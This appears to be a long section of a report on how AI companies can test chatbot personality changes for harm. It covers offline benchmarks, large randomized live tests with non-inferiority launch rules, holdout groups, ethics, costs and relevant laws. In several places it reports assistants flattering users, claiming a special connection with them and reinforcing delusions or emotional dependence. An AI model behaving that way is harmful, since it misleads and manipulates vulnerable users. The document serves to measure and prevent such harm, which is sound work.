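The best way to check all these tests would be to see whether they predict what happens with real users. Meta compared its offline engagement predictor with past A/B tests, and a lab could do the same for a delusion benchmark. It would score each past version offline, count harmful replies in live conversations with that version, and see whether the versions with worse scores also gave more harmful replies. OpenAI's conflicting results for GPT-5.6 suggest that offline scores sometimes don't match what happens in live conversations.

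### Harm outside the conversation

Even a benchmark that perfectly predicted an assistant's replies would miss harm to users' lives, because simulated users have no friendships, jobs or sleep that could suffer. A lab can count replies that might encourage dependence, such as claims of a unique connection with the user, which appeared in 25.2% of the relevant replies from Grok 4.20 and 0.9% of those from GPT-5.4. But it can't learn from these counts how many people would become dependent.

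Some of this harm may occur without any bad replies. A judge would find nothing wrong with a good recipe, even if the user would otherwise have called a relative for it. People may also lose the habit of making their own decisions after a long series of sensible suggestions, or grieve when the company replaces a personality they have grown attached to.

A lab needs to find out how much each chat changes the user. It could simulate six months of daily chats in an afternoon, but whoever built the simulation would have to assume the size of that change.

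## How should a live test of a personality change be run?

To find out how months of conversation change people, a company has to give a new personality to some of its real users and follow them. It can use its existing A/B testing system, but it needs to run the test for longer, measure harm as well as approval, and decide in advance how much added harm would block a launch.

The table lists the main parts of a live test. Some are common on online platforms or in research, while others are proposals with no published track record for chatbots.

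| Part of the test | Status |
|---|---|
| Assign users at random and widen the rollout in stages | Established on online platforms |
| Count harmful replies during the live test | OpenAI did this for GPT-5.6 |
| Survey a panel of consenting users for months | Established in research, proposed for launches |
| Launch only if the data rule out more than a set amount of added harm | Established in drug trials, proposed for personalities |
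| Keep some users on the old version for months | Established on platforms for a few major changes |
| Assign each user a level of a trait, such as warmth, and keep it when the model changes | Proposed |
| Get approval from an independent committee | Established in university research, proposed for companies |

### What to measure

The main outcome should be the share of people whose conversations show a reinforced delusion or emotional dependence. A classifier can search the conversations of both groups, and clinicians who don't know which version each user had can check the ones it flags. The company should count people instead of messages, because one person in a delusional spiral can produce hundreds of flagged messages.

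The company can rarely tell from conversations whether someone has stopped phoning a friend, so it also needs a panel of users who agree to answer short surveys. It could survey them at the start, after two and four weeks, and after three and six months. If it assigns versions only after people have consented, the two halves of the panel will be alike. The surveys can reuse questions from earlier trials, such as how satisfied people are with their social lives, whom they would ask for advice and how sad they would be to lose the assistant.

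With about 6,300 completed surveys per version, the company would have an 80% chance of ruling out a fall of 0.05 standard deviations in social satisfaction, if there is no real fall. A fall of that size is a quarter of the difference that Ibrahim and colleagues found between sycophantic and neutral assistants.

Engagement is still useful as a secondary measure. A sharp drop may mean that people dislike the new version or can't get their work done with it. But a rise in engagement shouldn't offset a rise in harm.

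### How much added harm should block a launch?

Companies often launch a version if a test finds no significant increase in harm. This favors small tests, which can't detect much. Suppose a company tests each version on 50,000 people and finds signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of both groups. The 95% confidence interval would still allow for 33 extra cases per 100,000 users, beyond the usual 70. The company could truthfully report no significant increase even though harm might have risen by nearly half.

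A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the new version. Medical researchers use these tests to show that a more convenient drug isn't much worse than the existing one. The company chooses a margin, δ, which is the largest increase in harm it would accept. It launches only if the upper end of the confidence interval is below that margin:

$$(\hat{p}_B - \hat{p}_A) + 1.96 \times SE < \delta$$

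Suppose the margin is a tenth of the base rate, or 7 extra cases per 100,000 users. If the two versions are equally safe, the sample-size formula for rare harms gives the number of users needed for an 80% chance of passing:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2 \times 0.0007 \times 0.9993}{0.00007^2} \approx 2.2 \text{ million per version}$$

With that many users, 1.96 standard errors is 4.9 cases per 100,000. If the company measures an increase of 1 case per 100,000, the upper limit is 5.9 and the company can launch the new version. If it measures an increase of 3, the upper limit is 7.9 and the company can't launch, even though that increase isn't statistically significant. A version that truly raised harm by the full margin would pass only 2.5% of the time.

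These figures assume perfect detection. A classifier with 80% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity would raise the requirement to about 7.8 million users per version. If clinicians reviewed the flagged users, about 4,400 per version, and removed all the false alarms, 2.8 million users per version would be enough. Two groups of that size would be 0.7% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

The company should agree on the margin with outside clinicians and publish it before the test, because statistics can't determine how much added harm is acceptable. Across 800 million users, a one-tenth increase in the share showing signs of psychosis or mania means 56,000 more people each week. The company should also measure harm against a fixed earlier version, because allowing a further increase at every launch would let harm build up.

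A start-up can't run a test this large, but it can apply the same rule to a more common problem. If 5% of users receive excessive agreement, about 7,400 users per version are enough to rule out a rise of one percentage point. Passing would show that the assistant hasn't become much more agreeable, though it would provide little evidence about rare delusions.

### Widening the test in stages

A company shouldn't begin by giving an untested personality to millions of people. It can start small and expand only after reviewing the results.

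| Users per version | Length | What the company could detect |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 days | A rise from 5% to 6% in the share of users who receive excessive agreement |
| 100,000 | 2 weeks | An immediate doubling of signs of psychosis or mania |
| 2.8 million | 4 weeks | Whether any increase in those signs stays within the margin |
| Everyone gets the new version except the 2.8 million in the control group | 6 months | Harm that takes longer to appear |

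A version as flattering as HH would probably have failed within the first three days.

The company should write down in advance what would make it stop the test, such as a significant rise in harm or several severe cases that clinicians link to the new version. Frequent checks produce more false alarms. If the company looks at the results five times, a harmless version has about a 14% chance of appearing significantly different at least once. That risk is acceptable when deciding whether to stop, because a false alarm only causes a delay. But if the company checked every day and launched on the first favourable result, it would approve too many harmful versions. It should make launch decisions only on dates fixed beforehand.

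A four-week test is a compromise because it misses cases that appear later. If half of the extra cases take more than three weeks to appear, as in the earlier example of a slow spiral, about 60% will be visible after four weeks and 95% after three months. The company should treat a launch at four weeks as provisional and be ready to withdraw the new version.

### New, heavy and vulnerable users

An average can hide harm to a small group, so the company should also apply the launch rule separately to new users, who have no habits from the old version, heavy users, who have the most exposure, and people who may be vulnerable. This last group could include people whose earlier conversations contained signs of mania or suicidal thoughts, and panel members who reported a history of mental illness.

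The company should define these groups using data from before the test. If a new personality turns lonely people into heavy users, its heavy users will be lonelier than those of the old version, and comparing the two groups will be misleading.

Harm is easier to measure in a group where it is more common. If 2% of vulnerable users show signs of psychosis or mania, a test with a margin of one tenth of that rate needs about 77,000 vulnerable users per version. But every extra requirement gives a safe version another chance to fail. If a safe version has an 80% chance of passing in each of three groups, and the results are independent, it will pass in all three only 51% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about one and a half times as many users in each group.

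Memory should stay on during the test if it is on in the product, as Li and colleagues recommend in their comparison of AI with social media. In their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues randomised both the assistant's warmth and whether it had memory. Memory didn't make the assistant more engaging, but it moved people 3 points on a 100-point scale towards seeing it as a friend. The effect could be larger over a longer period.

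### Single-change and cumulative holdouts

After the launch, the control group becomes a holdout group. In a single-change holdout, these users miss one personality update but receive all later ones, so the comparison measures the effect of that update. In a cumulative holdout, they miss every personality update for six months, so the comparison measures their combined effect.

A cumulative holdout could reveal harm from eight updates that each looked acceptable, but not which one caused it. Sigerson and colleagues list this as an open problem and suggest short experiments on individual changes may help. A company could therefore test each update for a few weeks and also keep one cumulative holdout.

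The team running the test should replace the people in the holdout about every six months so that no one is kept on the old personality indefinitely. It should also add some new users to the holdout as they join, or the group will gradually stop resembling the public.

### How a careless test can hide harm

Careless measurement tends to make two versions look alike, which makes it harder to show an improvement but helps a harmful version pass a non-inferiority test.

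Contamination occurs when people in one group also use the other group's version, for example through a second account or one shared with their family. If a fifth of the people in the control group are using the new version, a 10% increase in harm will look like an increase of about 8%.

Training can cause contamination too. If the company trains both versions on ratings from everyone in the test, the old version may become more like the new one. The company could train each version only on its own group's ratings, but Sigerson and colleagues note that an algorithm may then behave differently in the test than it will after launch.

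Attrition, the loss of people during a test, can also hide harm. Even if a company counts everyone it assigned to a version, someone who leaves in distress produces no more conversations for a classifier to flag. The company should therefore also try to survey people who have left.

Paying participants helps limit dropout. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses, and 91% of those who started the four-week trial reached the final survey. Dropout didn't differ between versions. Suppose a company also loses about a tenth of the participants on each version, and those who respond are equally satisfied with their social lives under both. Dropouts from the new version would then have to be half a standard deviation less satisfied than dropouts from the old one for the overall difference to reach a margin of 0.05 standard deviations. The company could phone some of the dropouts to check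 whether a difference that large is plausible.

Activity bias arises because frequent users are more likely to enter a short test. A one-week test includes everyone who opens the app daily, but only about 21% of people who have a 1-in-30 chance of opening it each day. A company can reduce this bias by assigning every account to a test group in advance, enrolling people whenever they return, and giving more weight to the infrequent users it observes. This won't help with people who don't return before the test ends.

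### When the model changes before the test ends

OpenAI's August update to GPT-5.6 replaced a model from June. A six-month holdout starting in June would have compared people on an obsolete model with people who had used several newer ones. The comparison would have mixed the effects of personality with those of better reasoning, different safety training and new features. The holdout users would also have missed those improvements.

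A company can avoid much of this problem by randomising a trait instead of a model. For example, it could assign half of the users in the experiment to the current level of warmth and half to a lower level. Every new model would come in both settings, and each user would keep the same setting for six months. If Z is 1 in a month when a user has the warmer setting and 0 otherwise, and Y is the user's wellbeing at the end, the effect of six months of extra warmth is

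$$\tau = E[Y(1,1,1,1,1,1)] - E[Y(0,0,0,0,0,0)]$$

Sigerson and colleagues suggest defining the effect of an evolving treatment as a comparison between sequences like these. Everyone still gets the newest model, and the result may also apply to future models.

The difference in warmth is hard to keep the same from one model to the next. Kirk and colleagues prompted two models to seek a relationship with the user at various intensities. Each extra unit of intensity raised the score on their ten-point scale by 0.78 points for GPT-4o and 1.83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A prompt might therefore have less than half the effect on a new model that it had on the old one.

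The company would need to have people rate each new model, then adjust the two settings until the ratings differed by the usual amount. Kirk and colleagues did a similar calibration with 297 people before their main trial. A steering vector is harder for users to override than a prompt, but each new model would need its own vector, and very strong steering made the model worse at other tasks. Kirk and colleagues' vector also increased sycophancy, so the company should measure sycophancy as well as the trait it intends to change.

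Some personality changes are hard to reproduce with a prompt or a vector. HH's flattery came from several changes to its training, and prompting another model to flatter people might not have the same effects. A cumulative holdout can test such changes, but the users in it also miss unrelated improvements that the company can't separate from the personality.

A few long tests can also make short ones more informative. After several six-month experiments on warmth, a company could check whether harm measured in the first month predicted harm at the end, at least for changes in warmth.

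If a company can run only one long experiment, it should probably randomise a trait, because the treatment can continue after the model is retired. A cumulative holdout would be better if the company mainly cares about the combined effect of everything it has launched.

### Is it ethical to test for a suspected harm?

Companies usually run A/B tests without asking each user for permission. This is easier to defend when testing the colour of a button than when testing a personality that might deepen a user's delusion. A company could tell all users that it tests personalities, let them opt out, and ask for specific consent to surveys and long experiments. If vulnerable people were more likely to opt out, though, the test would underestimate the harm.

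A company shouldn't give people a version that it believes is harmful just to measure the damage. If simulated conversations show that a candidate reinforces more delusions than the current version, the company should fix it before any live test. But if the company doesn't know which version is safer and would otherwise launch the new one to everyone, testing it on fewer users first limits any harm. Suppose the new version causes 7 extra cases per 100,000 users each week. A test on 2.8 million people would add about 200 cases a week, compared with 56,000 after a launch to all 800 million.

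In a long experiment on warmth or agreement, the company can reduce the risk further by comparing the current level with a lower one, so that nobody gets more of the suspected trait than they already do. The company should leave children out of any test of a warmer version. Common Sense Media, a child safety group, objects to technology companies using children as "guinea pigs", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

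Kirk and colleagues obtained approval from reviewers at the UK AI Security Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute, and informed consent from every participant. The trial had a button for reporting harm, which participants pressed only because of technical problems. A company could also submit its plans for review by an outside committee that includes clinicians. The committee should approve the margin, see the results for each version during the test and have the power to stop it, so that managers with growth targets don't make that decision alone.

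### Taking a personality away

Ending a test can hurt people who have grown attached to the version they were using, as replacing GPT-4o did. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day when OpenAI retired it, but 0.1% of 800 million users would be 800,000 people.

*The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) cites research in which people grieved when AI companions changed or disappeared. It also notes that a silent update can change how a relationship feels without the user realising that the company caused it. The user might conclude that the chatbot has lost interest in them.

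A company should warn people before a test ends, explain what will change and let them keep their conversations. It might also reduce the assistant's warmth gradually over several weeks, and could vary the speed at random to learn whether a slower change is easier for people.

The distress users feel when a warm personality is withdrawn should count as a harm of launching it. If people become attached within weeks, the company can't fully undo the launch by restoring the old version. This is another reason to expand a test slowly. But that distress doesn't justify keeping a dangerous version running, since more people would become attached to it every month.

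### What the law requires

As of December 2026, laws in California, New York and the European Union restrict some chatbot behaviour, but none requires a long randomised test before a company changes an assistant's personality. The strictest state rules on emotional dependence protect only children.

California's SB 243 covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains that operators must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts and must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. When they know a user is a child, they must also remind the child at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

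In September 2026 California adopted a stricter law for children, SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported it. The law's main duties begin on 1 July 2027. Operators that admit children must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified companion chatbot, and must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026).

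A substantial modification is an update to a chatbot that "materially changes its functionality or performance", and the law doesn't specify whether a new tone would count. A cautious company would assume it would, because the law also requires reasonable measures against excessive flattery, claims of a special relationship and encouragement to rely on the chatbot for emotional support. By default, children can chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot can't use past conversations, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and 17. A test on adults using a chatbot that remembers past conversations may therefore poorly predict the effects on children.

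Large operators must also have an independent child safety audit by 2029, and another before any substantial modification that their own assessment finds would increase the risk to children. Penalties can reach $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and $15,000 for intentional ones.

Since 2025, New York has required AI companions to provide crisis referrals and regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a human. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, these duties apply to users of all ages, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day. The law excludes systems used mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, as the law firm Nelson Mullins explains, so companies may dispute whether it covers a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

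A second New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It bans a dozen features in companion chatbots for under-18s, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026). Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the banned features include building emotional dependency, and that violations can bring a penalty of up to $25,000. A company that assigned New York teenagers to a personality designed to make them dependent could break this law even if it never launched that version.

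The EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people when they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious. It also bans deliberately manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. The Act doesn't mention sycophancy, and it's unclear whether the ban would cover flattery that emerged by accident in training. EU data protection law treats information about mental health as sensitive, so a company running the test would need explicit consent or another specific legal ground before searching conversations for signs of delusion.

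### Cost, delay and privacy

Li and colleagues describe cost and delay as the main objection to studying people over time. They answer that the amount of evidence needed should depend on the product, so a tool for a single task needs much less testing than a permanent personal adviser. By the same reasoning, a company could skip the long test for a change that only shortens greetings.

A large company could afford the full test. If clinicians spent 15 minutes on each of the roughly 8,700 flagged users, the review would take about 2,200 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. A panel of 14,000 people who each completed five ten-minute surveys at £12 an hour would cost about £140,000. Engineers would also have to maintain the old version, which could cost more than either the review or the panel.

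The test would slow down some improvements, which is a real drawback. A company can release better mathematics or coding immediately if it can keep the old personality. If it can't separate the two, as seemed to be the case with GG, users will have to wait at least a month. The six-month holdout adds no further delay because it starts after the launch.

Privacy is harder to protect. Li and colleagues warn that safety research must not be used to justify unlimited surveillance, and recommend collecting little data, limiting how long the company keeps it and controlling who can see it. A classifier could report only the number of flagged users in each group. But without clinicians to remove false alarms, the test would need 7.8 million users per version instead of 2.8 million. A company with enough users can therefore protect privacy by running a larger test. Some people will object even to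 automatic scanning, and the only real answer is to let them opt out.

A slow test can also delay a safer version. Suppose a new personality would reduce the share of users showing signs of psychosis or mania from 0.07% to 0.05%. With 800 million users, each week of delay would leave 160,000 more people showing those signs. But a version that much safer could pass the launch rule in a test with fewer than 200,000 users per version, so the company could plan an early decision date for versions it expects to reduce harm. In an emergency like the HH launch, it should restore a safer version immediately and study the effects afterwards.

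Likewise, if the results show that the old version is more dangerous, the company should move the holdout users to the new one, even though it will lose the rest of the data.
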